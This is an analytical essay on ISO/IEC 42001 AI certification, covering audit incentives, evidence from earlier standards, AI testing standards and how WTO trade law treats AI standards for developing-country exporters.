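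If that bank also wants proof of compliance with the AI Act, the firm would face a further cost of between $27,000 and $46,000 for one system, based on the estimate Mills reports and the exchange rate the World Bank uses for its German prices. If this cost arises only once, adding it to the $30,000 for certification would raise the extra exports a ten-person firm needs at a 20 percent margin to between $96,000 and $127,000 a year, or roughly a third to two-fifths of its sales. The real total should be lower, because the two standards overlap and some of the work would count towards both. A voucher for the ISO certificate would still leave the firm to pay the full cost of complying with the AI Act, which it can avoid only by staying out of the European market.

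## Whether certification changes what firms do

Certification adds to AI safety only if it leads firms to do something they would otherwise have skipped, such as testing a model before releasing it. A firm can earn back the cost of its certificate without changing how it works, and an export ministry might be content with that. Older standards have brought real changes in some firms and little beyond paperwork in others. Auditors paid by the firms they audit have little incentive to distinguish real changes from paperwork.

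### What certified firms gain

The World Bank reviewed 28 studies of firms that had adopted standards. Some studies covered several standards or outcomes, so together they give 48 results. Of these, 41 are positive, four show no statistically significant effect and three are negative.

| Outcome | Positive | No significant effect | Negative | Share from developing countries | Share using econometric methods |
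|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales growth | 12 | 0 | 0 | 42% | 67% |
| Profit growth | 13 | 1 | 2 | 56% | 69% |
| Employment growth | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Wages | 3 | 0 | 0 | 67% | 100% |
| Productivity | 7 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 89% |
| Exports | 4 | 2 | 0 | 67% | 67% |

A count like this gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large, careful one. It may also overstate how well standards work, because 26 of the 28 studies are peer-reviewed and journals are more likely to publish papers that find an effect.

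A bigger difficulty is that none of the six outcomes is a working practice. Sales, profits and exports can all rise because buyers trust the certificate, even if the firm works as before. Productivity, or how much a firm produces with the same workers and machines, comes closest to measuring how it works. The World Bank cites productivity gains of 2.4 to 17.6 percent in Central America, about 4.5 percent in China and smaller ones in Southeast Asia. But productivity can also rise without any change in practice. If a shirt factory has idle sewing machines and its certificate brings in orders, output per worker goes up although everyone sews the same way.

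Certified firms have a larger sales advantage in low- and middle-income countries, which the World Bank takes as a sign that certificates do more for firms that buyers don't know. That may be right, but the same pattern could appear if certificates had no effect.

Two hypothetical countries have 20 firms each, all with the same number of workers. In both countries, the best firm sells $4 million a year, the next seven sell $2 million each and the other twelve $1 million each. In the poorer country, only the best firm certifies, and it sells 2.9 times as much as the average of the other 19. In the richer country, the best eight certify, and they sell on average 2.25 times as much as the rest. The advantage looks bigger in the poorer country only because fewer firms there certify.

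### Which comparisons can show cause

*International Quality Certification and Business Performance of Indian Firms* (Ali and Yusuf, 2021) used a World Bank survey of 9,281 firms, 44.9 percent of which had an international quality certificate. It found that certified and uncertified firms differed significantly in their characteristics. A simple comparison of the two groups therefore can't show what certification does, because firms that differ before they certify will probably perform differently afterwards too.

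Researchers can adjust for a firm's size and sector, but seldom for the quality of its managers. Following the same firms over time, as the trade studies did with pairs of countries, doesn't help if a firm hires a new director who reorganises the factory and applies for a certificate in the same year. Researchers will then attribute the effects of the director's work to the certificate.

A good instrumental variable could deal with this problem, but they are rare. Random assignment is the most convincing method because chance alone decides which firms change. The World Bank groups these methods together as "econometric", so the 89 percent in the productivity row doesn't guarantee that those results are causal. The results make it likely that adopting a standard helps many firms produce more, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from better work.

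### Certificates without change

Environmental standards allow a more direct test because researchers can measure what the standard is supposed to improve. Research published in 2011 found that, overall, facilities with ISO 14001 certificates did not have significantly better environmental performance than those without. Only the certified facilities that had implemented the requirements well outperformed uncertified ones, although those that had implemented them poorly held the same certificate.

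Suppose 40 of 100 certified factories cut their waste by 10 percent and the other 60 only write the required documents. The average cut is 4 percent, which might be too small to show up in a survey, and a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell which factories made the cuts. Supporters of standards can fairly say that the requirements worked where firms followed them. But auditors are supposed to catch the firms that don't, and in this case they passed both groups.

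### Who chooses and pays the auditor

One explanation is that auditors are too inexperienced to notice. Another is that they notice but keep quiet because the firm chose them, pays them and can replace them next year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that provides the best evidence on the second explanation.

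Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and send a report to the state regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to requalify every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Yet auditors and people at the plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it would cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

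The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to this kind of audit. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurement and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers went back, unannounced, to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
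- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings sat just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent, to about 6 percent of audits. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character or skill.

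The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. Honest audits therefore changed what plants did, in a setting where a regulator with the power to punish them acted on the reports.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of each one. They also warn that the result may not hold in other sectors or countries. But they point out that firms choose and pay their auditors for ISO 14001 in the same way. The same is true of ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation bodies add a layer of supervision, but Gujarat's auditors also had a supervisor and rules on independence, so it would be rash to assume that accreditation solves the problem.

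Checking an ISO/IEC 42001 audit can be harder than checking a smokestack, because auditors must judge whether a risk assessment is sensible, and two of them might disagree in good faith. But where the firm has tested a model and recorded the result, checking is easier than in Gujarat, because emissions change from week to week, whereas a firm can store the model and the test data so that another team can rerun the test. If the Nairobi lender reports that its approval rates for equally reliable men and women differ by 1.9 percentage points, just inside its limit of two, an independent tester could repeat the calculation for little more than the cost of a day's work.

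In the Gujarat experiment, dishonest audits cost very little, so a government that tries to help small firms by driving down audit fees may end up with worthless certificates. Subsidizing audits with an ordinary voucher still lets the firm pick its own auditor. If the government instead paid the auditor directly, assigned auditors to firms at random and had a fraction of the audits repeated, it would spend somewhat more per firm but get much better information. This wouldn't suit every country, since random assignment requires several competent auditors.

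### How Indian software firms used ISO 9001

Indian software companies in the 1990s were in roughly the same position as an AI start-up in Nairobi or Dhaka today. They were small and young, they sold a service that foreign clients found hard to judge, and most of those clients had never heard of them. The number of firms with ISO 9001 certificates rose from 16 in 1994–95 to 89 in 1997–98, helped by government subsidies and by a trade association that wanted every firm with more than ten employees to get certified.

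Arora and Asundi (1999), in *Quality Certification and the Economics of Contract Software Development*, studied 95 of these firms and also interviewed managers at more than 20 Indian companies and 12 of their American clients. They wanted to know whether certification made the software better or only reassured customers. Since they couldn't measure the software itself, they started from a simple identity:

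revenue = average price of a programmer's work × number of programmers

If certification improves quality, clients should pay more for each programmer's work, which should raise revenue per employee. If it mainly works as a signal, a certified firm should win more contracts and hire more programmers while charging about the same rate.

The results fit the second account much better. Certified firms grew more the longer they had held the certificate, but the direct effect on their rates ranged from close to zero to modest across estimates. For a typical firm with 200 programmers and $3.1 million in revenue, the more cautious estimate implies that one more year of certification added 62 programmers and about $1.4 million in revenue. A second estimate, which allows for the possibility that successful firms are more likely to certify, gives 117 programmers and $3.4 million.

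Those numbers are too large to take at face value, and Arora and Asundi had expected smaller ones. The industry was growing by about 50 percent a year at the time. To isolate the effect of certification, the second estimate relies partly on whether a firm's shares were publicly traded, assuming that traded firms have more reason to certify. But traded firms may also grow faster because they can raise money more easily. Hardly any of the managers Arora and Asundi spoke to or surveyed named finance as an important problem, however, which weakens this objection.

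Prices are also an imperfect measure of quality. An Indian firm charged $90,000 to $100,000 for a year of a programmer's work at the client's offices and $30,000 to $35,000 for a year of work in India, although the work in India was often more profitable. If certification persuaded clients to have more work done in India, average rates would fall even as quality improved. A satisfied client might also reward good work with a second contract instead of a higher rate, and several clients said this happened.

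In the interviews, one manager in Delhi remarked that ISO standards let a company turn out low-quality products consistently. Many firms saw the certificate as a marketing tool, and a senior consultant who audited them called it a way to get a "foot in the door". But some firms did change how they worked. Managers at companies that had held the certificate for some time said written procedures helped them estimate projects, bring in inexperienced programmers and cope when experienced ones left. Most of these firms had gone on to more demanding quality programmes, so the certificate may have started the change or may have been an early step for managers who already wanted it.

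One of those programmes was the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), an American framework with five levels that, unlike ISO 9001, is specific to software and prescribes practices for each level. According to *Certification in the Indian Offshore IT Services Industry*, which covers 1997 to 2002, CMM certification raised exports without improving firms' cost structure, and firms that were already efficient were more likely to certify. These results support the idea that a certificate can identify good firms more than the idea that certification makes firms better. Certification might still have helped firms deliver software with fewer faults at the same cost.

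A certificate loses value as a signal when more firms have it. Some managers told Arora and Asundi in 1999 that this was already happening to ISO 9001. *Contingent Effects of Quality Signaling*, also about Indian software firms and CMM, found that a certificate did more for a firm's exports when few of its competitors had one. Better working practices wouldn't lose their value this way. A firm that wants only the marketing benefit therefore has a reason to certify early but little reason to keep improving once its rivals are certified too.

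Lamin and Livanis (2020), in *Do third-party certifications work in a weak institutional environment?*, also studied ISO 9000 in Indian software and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that foreign buyers who associate a country with weak institutions expect poor work from its firms and discount their certificates. In their summary for managers, *Do certifications help companies from developing markets*, they say that companies from rich countries gain more from certification, and that it is least valuable to firms from countries with weak regulators in industries that are not yet well established.

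This result can be consistent with the growth that Arora and Asundi found, because the two comparisons differ. An ISO 9001 certificate could help a firm in Bangalore win work over an uncertified local competitor, yet impress an American client less than the same certificate held by a firm in Ohio. This result fits less well with the World Bank's finding on sales, which is another reason to treat that finding carefully. Because AI is a very new industry, buyers will probably discount an African AI firm's certificate at first.

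The software precedent may understate how much good procedures matter in AI. American clients mostly designed their systems themselves and sent simple coding work to India. They tested the result before accepting it, so they caught many mistakes and had little reason to pay extra for careful work. The Nairobi lender designs its whole model, including the choice of data and the definition of a good borrower. Design mistakes cost more to repair, and an acceptance test can easily miss them.

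### Whether ISO/IEC 42001 makes AI safer

Sceptics can make a strong case from the text of ISO/IEC 42001 alone, since a firm writes its own risk criteria and auditors need not run the model. The standard also requires the firm to identify risks that affect its own AI objectives, and a lender that aims for growth and few defaults will look first for threats to growth and repayment. It may never notice that its model rejects reliable traders, because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The Delhi manager's remark applies here too, since a firm could release unfair models year after year while completing its paperwork correctly.

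Defenders reply that testing requires somebody with the job, the data, the time and enough authority to hold up a release, and that a management system is a way to arrange this. Suppose the lender's plan says that an analyst will compare approval rates for men and women every month. If the auditors sample the records and find no comparison for May and June, they can report a failing, and the lender has to correct it to keep its certificate. Without the plan, the lender could have moved the analyst to other work and no outsider would have known.

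Before ISO/IEC 42001 existed, Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, hoped that standards for how developers work would spread "a culture of safety and responsibility" among them through regular use and enforcement. But Cihon expected market forces to do little for practices that customers never see, such as safety in basic research, and noted that leading AI laboratories were largely absent from the standards committees. OpenAI and Anthropic have since obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so customers evidently exert some pressure. Certification may not change a laboratory's culture, however, and its scope may leave out the research that Cihon worried about most.

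Procedures matter more for systems that keep changing. A single test before release may reveal little about an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks with limited supervision) if its behaviour shifts in use. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways its maker can't trace cannot currently meet the requirements of the EU AI Act. To trace such drift, a company has to log what the agent does, compare the logs over time and assign someone to review them. A company with an excellent test laboratory could still neglect these management tasks.

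Both sides have a point, because the auditor holds a firm mainly to its own plan. An audit helps to make sure that a firm runs monthly tests for unfair refusals if its plan includes them, but not if the plan includes only a yearly review of complaints. The standard does require a risk assessment and an impact assessment, which may lead some firms to discover a danger they had overlooked. But the firms most likely to gain are those that already want to test their systems and lack the organisation to do it reliably. This fits the record of ISO 14001 and of Indian software, where the benefits went to firms that took the requirements seriously.

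Buyers can ask for more than the certificate. The European bank, for example, could ask to see the lender's risk criteria, the list of controls it chose and the results of its last few tests. This would take the bank's staff perhaps a few days, and would show whether the lender runs tests or only has the documents.

### Standards that describe the tests

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers how to test an AI system, which ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open. According to MLCommons, whose open benchmarks both parts cite, part 2 covers testing techniques from development through use, and part 3 covers verification and validation. Verification checks whether the developers built what they specified, and validation checks whether the result does what its users need. The lender's model might pass verification but fail validation if it predicts repayment accurately for salaried workers, as specified, while most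 applicants are market traders. Part 3 describes ways to investigate such questions, including simulation and formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system has a given property.

MLCommons also describes its work on part 8, then a draft, which is about what makes a benchmark useful. Part 8 also covers the quality of generative AI systems that respond to prompts, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. This is closer to what most people mean by AI safety than anything an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has to examine.

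Testing standards also have limits. Someone still has to decide how large a difference in approval rates is acceptable. The MLCommons benchmarks are only examples, so a developer can use other tests and still follow the standards. A firm can also do well on a public benchmark by preparing for its questions. A test shows how an AI system performed on one occasion, while a good management system should ensure that someone repeats the test after the next update.

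The two kinds of standard would therefore work better together. A firm could name a test from ISO/IEC 42119 as one of its controls under ISO/IEC 42001, set a limit and commit to running the test before each release. The auditor would then have something concrete to check. MLCommons has contributed to another draft, ISO/IEC 42003, which gives guidance on applying ISO/IEC 42001, and it wants the text to show how firms can use benchmarks throughout development instead of only at the end. Firms wouldn't have to follow the guidance, so one that wants the certificate for marketing could still choose easier controls.

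For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, focusing on fairness in large language models. They conclude that bodies such as ISO should write standards for well-understood problems and leave detailed technical specifications for new problems to faster organisations, with which they could partner. On this view, ISO/IEC 42001 can reasonably require a firm to test for bias, while a group like MLCommons keeps the tests up to date. A small firm would still have to work out which of the many available tests suits its product.

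The most useful evidence on whether ISO/IEC 42001 improves safety would come from comparing certified and uncertified AI developers, with outside testers running the same tests on both groups' systems before and after certification. Such a study would be hard even to begin because, as Roberts and Ziosi note, no public dataset shows who has adopted which standards. Researchers could collect names from press releases, but firms seldom announce that they failed an audit or let a certificate lapse. They would also have to check what each certificate covers, because a company may have certified one product but built the model under test in another department.

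## How world trade law treats AI standards

A government that thinks a foreign AI rule is unfair to its exporters can object at the World Trade Organization, whose TBT Agreement has governed technical rules for goods since 1995. The agreement restrains governments from using such rules to keep imports out and pushes them to base the rules on international standards. Both effects are much weaker for software supplied as a service, and the agreement may not apply to contracts with private customers at all. Most of the known demand for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates comes from private customers, so trade law currently helps or harms AI firms in poorer countries less than its supporters and critics expect.

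A second hypothetical firm in Nairobi builds a microscope with software that finds malaria parasites in blood samples. It ships the microscope abroad, while the lender sends its credit-scoring model to the European bank over the internet.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal weight

Suppose a country that imports the microscope decides to regulate medical AI. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, it must treat imports no worse than similar local products, and its rules must not restrict trade more than a legitimate purpose requires. Under Article 2.4, if relevant international standards exist or their completion is "imminent", the government must also use them, or their relevant parts, as a basis for its own rules.

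A government may depart from a standard that would be "an ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving the government's purpose, for instance because of climate, geography or basic technological problems. A country with poor internet connections could probably reject a standard that relied on constant online monitoring.

An ISO standard is voluntary for the microscope maker until a government copies it into law, but Article 2.4 gives governments a legal reason to do so.

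Peru used Article 2.4 successfully in *EC – Sardines*. European law reserved the name "sardines" on preserved fish for a species caught mainly in European waters, so Peru could not use it for its Pacific species. A standard from the Codex Alimentarius, the UN's food standards body, allowed the name for other species if the label added a qualifying word, as in "Pacific sardines". In 2002 the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, ruled that the European law contradicted the Codex standard and so could not be based on it. The EU settled with Peru the next year and allowed the name for other species. A developing country had used an international standard to get into a rich market, as supporters of standards would hope.

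The same ruling made later complaints harder to win by requiring the complaining country to prove that the international standard would be effective and appropriate for the other government's purpose. Peru proved this in a case about labels on tinned fish, but it would be much harder to prove for an AI standard that leaves the important choices to the firm.

Article 2.5 also gives a government that follows an international standard some protection in a dispute. If its rule is "in accordance with" the standard, panels (the WTO's judges of first instance) must presume that the rule creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade, unless the other side proves otherwise. Being "in accordance with" a standard requires closer agreement with it than using it as a basis. The rule must also serve one of the purposes the agreement names: national security, preventing deception, protecting the environment,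 or protecting the health or safety of people, animals or plants.

A rule on malaria microscopes would qualify for the presumption because it protects health, but a rule against unfair refusals of credit probably would not. The agreement's list of legitimate purposes is open-ended, so a government may still regulate unfair lending, but it would have to defend the rule without the presumption. International standards therefore give governments more legal protection for AI rules about physical safety than for rules about discrimination.

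A government that copies an international standard also doesn't have to notify other WTO members of its draft rule. It must do so only if the rule could significantly affect trade and either departs from the relevant international standard or has no such standard to follow. Kenya's exporters might therefore get no early warning of a foreign rule that follows an ISO standard closely. The foreign government must still publish the rule and normally give firms a reasonable time to adapt.

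This supports the critics' complaint that trade law protects standards that poorer countries did not write. If an ISO committee adopts a requirement that small firms can barely afford, and an importing country copies it to protect health, Kenya has to overcome a presumption in that country's favor to win a dispute. But governments can also win without the presumption. In a dispute over its law requiring plain tobacco packaging, Australia argued that guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty were an international standard. The panel disagreed in 2018, but Australia still won because the complainants, all developing countries, had not shown that the law restricted trade more than necessary. The Appellate Body upheld that result in 2020.

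### Which bodies write international standards

The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health names three bodies whose standards count as international. The TBT Agreement, which covers nearly all other products, doesn't name any and defines an international body only as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members.

Governments have disagreed about how to apply this definition. The EU has tended to favour ISO, the IEC and the ITU, while the United States has argued that any body with a sufficiently open process should qualify, including the American-based IEEE, an association of engineers. The disagreement matters for AI because all four bodies write AI standards. Da Fonseca Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, counted 31 published standards from SC 42 and more than 100 from the ITU. Article 2.4 gives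 a regulator no way to choose between relevant standards that conflict.

In 2000 the committee that oversees the TBT Agreement adopted Six Principles for developing international standards:

- Transparency means publishing work programmes and drafts early enough for outsiders to comment.
- Openness means letting bodies from all WTO members take part at every stage, without discrimination.
- Impartiality and consensus mean favouring no supplier, country or region and trying to reconcile conflicting views.
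- Effectiveness and relevance mean responding to real regulatory and market needs.
- Coherence means avoiding overlap with the work of other international bodies.
- The development dimension means looking for practical ways to help developing countries take part, so that the process does not exclude them in practice.

The principles gained more legal force in 2012, in *US – Tuna II*. Mexico had challenged American rules for "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, relying on a definition agreed under an international dolphin conservation programme. The Appellate Body used the Six Principles to interpret the TBT Agreement and held that the programme was not an international standardising body, because new countries could join only by invitation and the existing parties had to agree on each invitation.

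ISO formally passes this test because every country's national standards body can apply to join. A country that could not afford to attend SC 42 might still argue that the committee is not open in practice and that its work therefore falls short of the principles. That argument would be new, and a panel might well reject it, since the principle on development is much vaguer than a rule about who may join. CEN admits only European members, so it is a regional body, and the EU cannot use its standard EN 18286 to gain the presumption in Article 2.5.

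ISO/IEC 42001 could fit less easily within the agreement's definition of a standard, which covers rules "for products or related processes and production methods". In a 2014 dispute over the EU's ban on seal products, the Appellate Body said that a production method must have a sufficient link to a product's characteristics. A requirement to test the microscope's software before each release has such a link, but a requirement that top management write an AI policy may not. A panel could therefore treat only parts of ISO/IEC 42001 as relevant to a rule on microscopes, which would weaken any legal pressure to adopt the whole standard.

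### Certificates and national standards

Article 5.4 applies a similar duty to conformity assessment. When a government requires proof that products meet a regulation or standard, it must base its procedures on any relevant guides from international standardising bodies. If the importing country asked microscope makers for certificates, it would have reason under Article 5.4 to follow ISO/IEC 42006, which requires auditors who have worked with AI.

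The exceptions here are wider than in Article 2.4 and expressly include "infrastructural problems". A country with no experienced AI auditors could use this exception to accept less experienced ones for a time, though it must explain the departure if another member asks. Governments that follow the international guides gain no presumption like the one in Article 2.5, and their checks must still be no stricter than necessary for adequate confidence in the product.

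Article 6 requires governments to accept foreign certificates "whenever possible", but only if they are satisfied that the foreign procedures give assurance equivalent to their own. They must take accreditation into account when judging a foreign certifier's competence. Kenya therefore has a better legal argument for having its certificates accepted if its accreditor has signed the Global ACI arrangement for AI management systems, but it has no right to acceptance. The agreement only encourages governments to negotiate mutual recognition.

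Voluntary national standards fall under the Code of Good Practice, an annex to the agreement. A standards body that follows the Code publishes its work programme at least every six months, allows at least 60 days for comments on a draft, takes those comments into account, and charges foreigners the same fees as locals, apart from delivery costs. It must also use existing international standards as a basis for its own. Governments must ensure that their central standards bodies comply, but for private and regional bodies they need only take the "reasonable measures" available to them.

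The Code covers national and regional bodies, so it gives Kenya no direct claim on ISO itself. But it helps ISO's texts spread, because a national body that decides to write a standard for managing AI has to start from ISO/IEC 42001 unless it has a good reason not to. The text can therefore enter many countries' catalogues of standards before their parliaments have debated AI.

The Code leaves standards bodies room to depart from international standards, as Europe shows. CEN adopted ISO/IEC 42001 but also helped write a separate standard, EN 18286, for the EU AI Act. A country that wanted Europe to rely on ISO/IEC 42001 alone could object under the Code. CEN could reply that the Code allows departures where an international standard gives too little protection, and that ISO/IEC 42001 lets each firm choose its own limits on risk. CEN would probably win that argument, so trade law is unlikely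 to spare small exporters the cost of meeting a second standard.

### What the agreement promises developing countries

Article 12 of the agreement grants developing countries "differential and more favourable treatment". Its main provisions match the three meanings of taking part in AI safety fairly well, but most oblige richer countries only to consider, advise or try.

Article 12.3 requires governments to take account of developing countries' special development, financial and trade needs when they write technical rules and standards, so that these don't create unnecessary obstacles to those countries' exports. The importing country would have to consider what its rule would cost the firm in Nairobi before it regulated AI in microscopes.

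Article 12.5 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires member governments to take reasonable measures so that international standards bodies operate in a way that "facilitates active and representative participation". The duty falls on them because ISO has not signed the treaty. The article sets no target for attendance and provides no money for travel. Under Article 12.6, members should also try to get standards bodies to consider writing standards for products of special interest to developing countries, if those countries ask. Kenya, for example, could ask for a standard on AI diagnosis in clinics with poor internet connections, but the standards body would decide whether the work was practicable.

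Article 11 requires members to give other members technical assistance if asked. This includes helping them set up national standards bodies, take part in international ones and establish bodies that assess conformity. Members must also advise foreign producers on how to use their certification systems, and give priority to the least developed countries. Malawi could ask Germany to help train AI auditors under these provisions. But the help comes on "mutually agreed terms and conditions", so Germany could offer only a two-day seminar even if Malawi needed a three-year apprenticeship.

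Under Article 12.4, other members should not expect a developing country to base its own rules on international standards that do not suit its development, financial and trade needs. Kenya could invoke this if it wrote its own testing rules for medical AI and another country complained that it had ignored ISO standards. The provision is less useful to exporters, because an importing country remains free to require that products meet a standard Kenya may be free to reject at home.

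Indonesia invoked Article 12.3 in *US – Clove Cigarettes*. In 2009 the United States banned flavoured cigarettes but exempted menthol. Most clove cigarettes on the American market came from Indonesia, while most menthol cigarettes were American. The panel held in 2011 that the article requires a government to consider a developing country's needs along with other matters, but does not oblige it to act on them. The panel rejected this claim because Indonesia had not shown that the United States failed to consider its needs.

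Mexico lost a similar claim later that year, in a dispute over American labels showing the origin of meat. The panel found that a government need not document how it took a developing country's needs into account. That makes a breach very hard to prove, because the best evidence would usually be in the regulator's files. An earlier panel had interpreted similar wording in the food safety agreement the same way when Argentina complained about European delays in approving genetically modified crops.

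Indonesia won two claims under more specific rules. The Appellate Body found that the ban treated Indonesian cigarettes worse than similar American ones. It also found that the United States had allowed too little time, only three months, before the ban took effect. Article 2.12 requires a "reasonable interval", which WTO ministers had agreed in 2001 normally means at least six months. The two countries settled in 2014, but the ban on clove cigarettes stayed in place.

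Six months may be more useful to AI exporters than the broader promise in Article 12.3, because a firm can plan around a date and its government can prove that a regulator missed one. But six months is short for a firm that must build a management system from scratch and then find an auditor.

### Whether the EU AI Act is a technical regulation

In *EC – Sardines*, the Appellate Body set out a three-part test it had developed in an earlier case about asbestos. A document is a technical regulation if it applies to an identifiable product or group of products, lays down one or more product characteristics, and makes compliance mandatory. The treaty's definition also covers related production methods.

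The malaria microscope easily meets the first condition, since panels can identify a product even if the law doesn't name it. The lender's model is harder to classify. Its use in judging creditworthiness makes it identifiable, but it may be a service rather than a product, and the TBT Agreement excludes services. *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0* (2021), a book chapter on digital manufacturing, notes that new technology is making goods and services harder to tell apart. WTO members have argued for decades about whether software delivered online is a good or a service.

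Much of the AI Act passes the second part of the test. High-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure, keep logs automatically and allow human oversight, which are all characteristics of the system. They must also carry the CE mark, and the treaty expressly includes marking requirements. Article 17, on quality management, is less certain to pass because it governs how the provider works. Under the approach in the seal dispute, its rules on testing are probably linked closely enough to the product, but some of its rules on internal responsibility may not be. Duties on deployers, such as the European bank, mostly concern how they use a system, so they fit the test poorly.

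The Act is mandatory, and companies that break it face fines. The harmonised standards are voluntary, but a WTO panel would also consider how they work in practice. In *US – Tuna II*, sellers could put tuna on the American market without a dolphin-safe label. The Appellate Body still treated the labelling rules as mandatory, because nobody could make a claim about dolphin safety without meeting them. EN 18286 differs because a provider can show by other means that it complies with Article 17. If regulators in practice accepted only the standard, a complainant would have a stronger case that it is mandatory.

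The AI Act's product requirements are therefore very likely a technical regulation for AI built into goods, and may be one for software sold alone. The EU acted on a similar view in 2021, when it notified the draft Act to the TBT Committee. *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0* observes of earlier digital measures that members that notify a draft show they consider it within the agreement's scope. But governments also notify out of caution, and a notification would not bind a panel. Da Fonseca Azevedo's list of open questions includes whether AI fits the TBT framework, what to call its elements, and how to regulate a technology that adapts after sale.

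### Where the agreement stops

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers government measures that affect trade in services, whatever technology delivers them, including AI. It therefore applies if the lender's model counts as a service. But foreign suppliers have a right to enter a country's market and receive equal treatment there only in the sectors that country has listed in its schedule of commitments, and only on the conditions it has set.

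Trade law could treat a lender's credit-scoring model as data processing or as a financial service. At least 77 countries have made commitments on data processing, but the GATS annex on financial services mentions "credit reference and analysis", which describes the model more closely. The more specific category usually prevails when two could apply, so the lender may be unable to rely on a data processing commitment. Governments have often promised less for financial services supplied from abroad, and they may also take measures to protect depositors or the stability of the financial system.

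Standards also carry less weight under the GATS, which contains no general duty to base regulation on them and no presumption like the one in Article 2.5. Panels must take account of international standards that the regulating country applies when they judge whether certain licensing rules and technical standards are acceptable. Some WTO members have since promised to encourage their authorities to adopt standards developed through open and transparent processes, but this is much weaker than the duty in Article 2.4. As a result, Kenya has more freedom to write its own rules for imported credit models, but Kenyan lenders have less protection against rules that differ in every market.

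The TBT Agreement also excludes purchasing specifications that public bodies write for their own needs. Article 1.4 leaves these to the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement, which requires public buyers to base specifications on international standards where appropriate. But that agreement binds only the members that have joined, and few developing countries have. If a public hospital in Europe asked for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in a tender for microscopes, Kenya could not challenge the requirement under the TBT Agreement.

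Governments in poorer countries can benefit from the same gap. Kenya's health ministry, for example, could require any AI microscope it buys to pass a test on Kenyan blood samples at a Kenyan university, without having to justify the test under Article 2.4. This would create paid work for local testers, which requiring only a management certificate would not.

The application of trade law is most disputed when private customers require a standard. In 2005 Saint Vincent and the Grenadines complained in the WTO's food safety committee about the standards that European supermarkets set for bananas, and members could not agree whether governments were responsible for them. The TBT Agreement requires governments to take reasonable measures to make private standards bodies and certifiers follow its rules. A bank that writes "ISO/IEC 42001 required" into a contract is arguably neither, because it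 has only chosen a standard that somebody else wrote and other firms audit.

| Who asks for the certificate | Main WTO agreement | Weight it gives to international standards |
|---|---|---|
| A government regulating AI inside goods | TBT Agreement | Strong: a duty to use them as a basis, and sometimes a presumption |
| A government regulating AI supplied as a service | GATS | Weak: panels take account of them in some cases |
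| A public body buying for its own use | Agreement on Government Procurement, for members that have joined | Moderate: a basis for specifications where appropriate |
| A private company | Disputed, possibly none | None that clearly binds the company |

These gaps affect ISO/IEC 42001 most because it applies to organisations, many of which supply software as a service to private companies. If the European bank's contract with the lender required the certificate, Kenya would have no clear legal grounds to complain, even if the risk were small and the cost high. The law would help more if governments wrote the certificate into rules for goods, but it would then also protect the standard.

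### What governments do at the TBT Committee

Most of the agreement's daily work happens without litigation. A government gives notice of a draft, other members comment, and any member that is still unhappy can raise a specific trade concern in the committee. This lets the member ask for reasons and seek changes, but not veto the draft. China raised a concern about the draft EU AI Act (number 736 in the WTO's list), and the EU still adopted the Act in 2024.

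By one estimate, WTO members had made more than 500 notifications and raised about 50 trade concerns on digital products by June 2025. Only some of these involve AI. *Trade Rules for Industry 4.0* describes notified measures on connected devices, 5G networks, 3D printers, drones and self-driving vehicles. Many of these measures concern security or the ability of devices to work together. Governments already use the committee for digital technology, but these figures are poor evidence of how the committee would handle an ISO management standard.

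The committee has also taken up AI standards directly. SUFE's *Committee reviews work on transparency, discusses AI, semiconductors, metrology in trade* (2025), a notice carried by a Shanghai university, announced a November 2025 session on international standards for AI and machine learning. A year later, speakers at a session on the Code of Good Practice discussed why developing countries struggle to set and apply international standards, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). They named limited money, scarce technical expertise and low awareness among the people affected. These sessions can spread knowledge, but they do not cover the cost of sending delegates.

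African governments are very active in one part of the system, the notification of new or changed measures. The WTO received 5,206 notifications in 2025, the most ever and 56 percent more than in 2019, according to its review of the year as carried by Business and Maritime West Africa. Seventeen African members submitted 46 percent of them, or roughly 2,400. Burundi, Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda were among the top ten notifiers.

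The figure is evidence that these five governments have working standards offices and know the WTO's procedures, which they could use when a foreign AI rule threatens their exporters. It does not show African influence over international standards. The five countries belong to the East African Community, which drafts common standards, and each may notify the same draft separately, so one text can count five times. A notification also records a rule that a country plans for its own market, often where no international standard exists or where the draft departs from one.

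Commenting on notifications takes staff. About 20 new ones arrive every working day, or 5,206 a year. An official in Nairobi has to spot the one that affects AI microscopes, find a firm that understands it and send comments before the deadline. A large company in Europe or the United States can pay a trade lawyer to do this.

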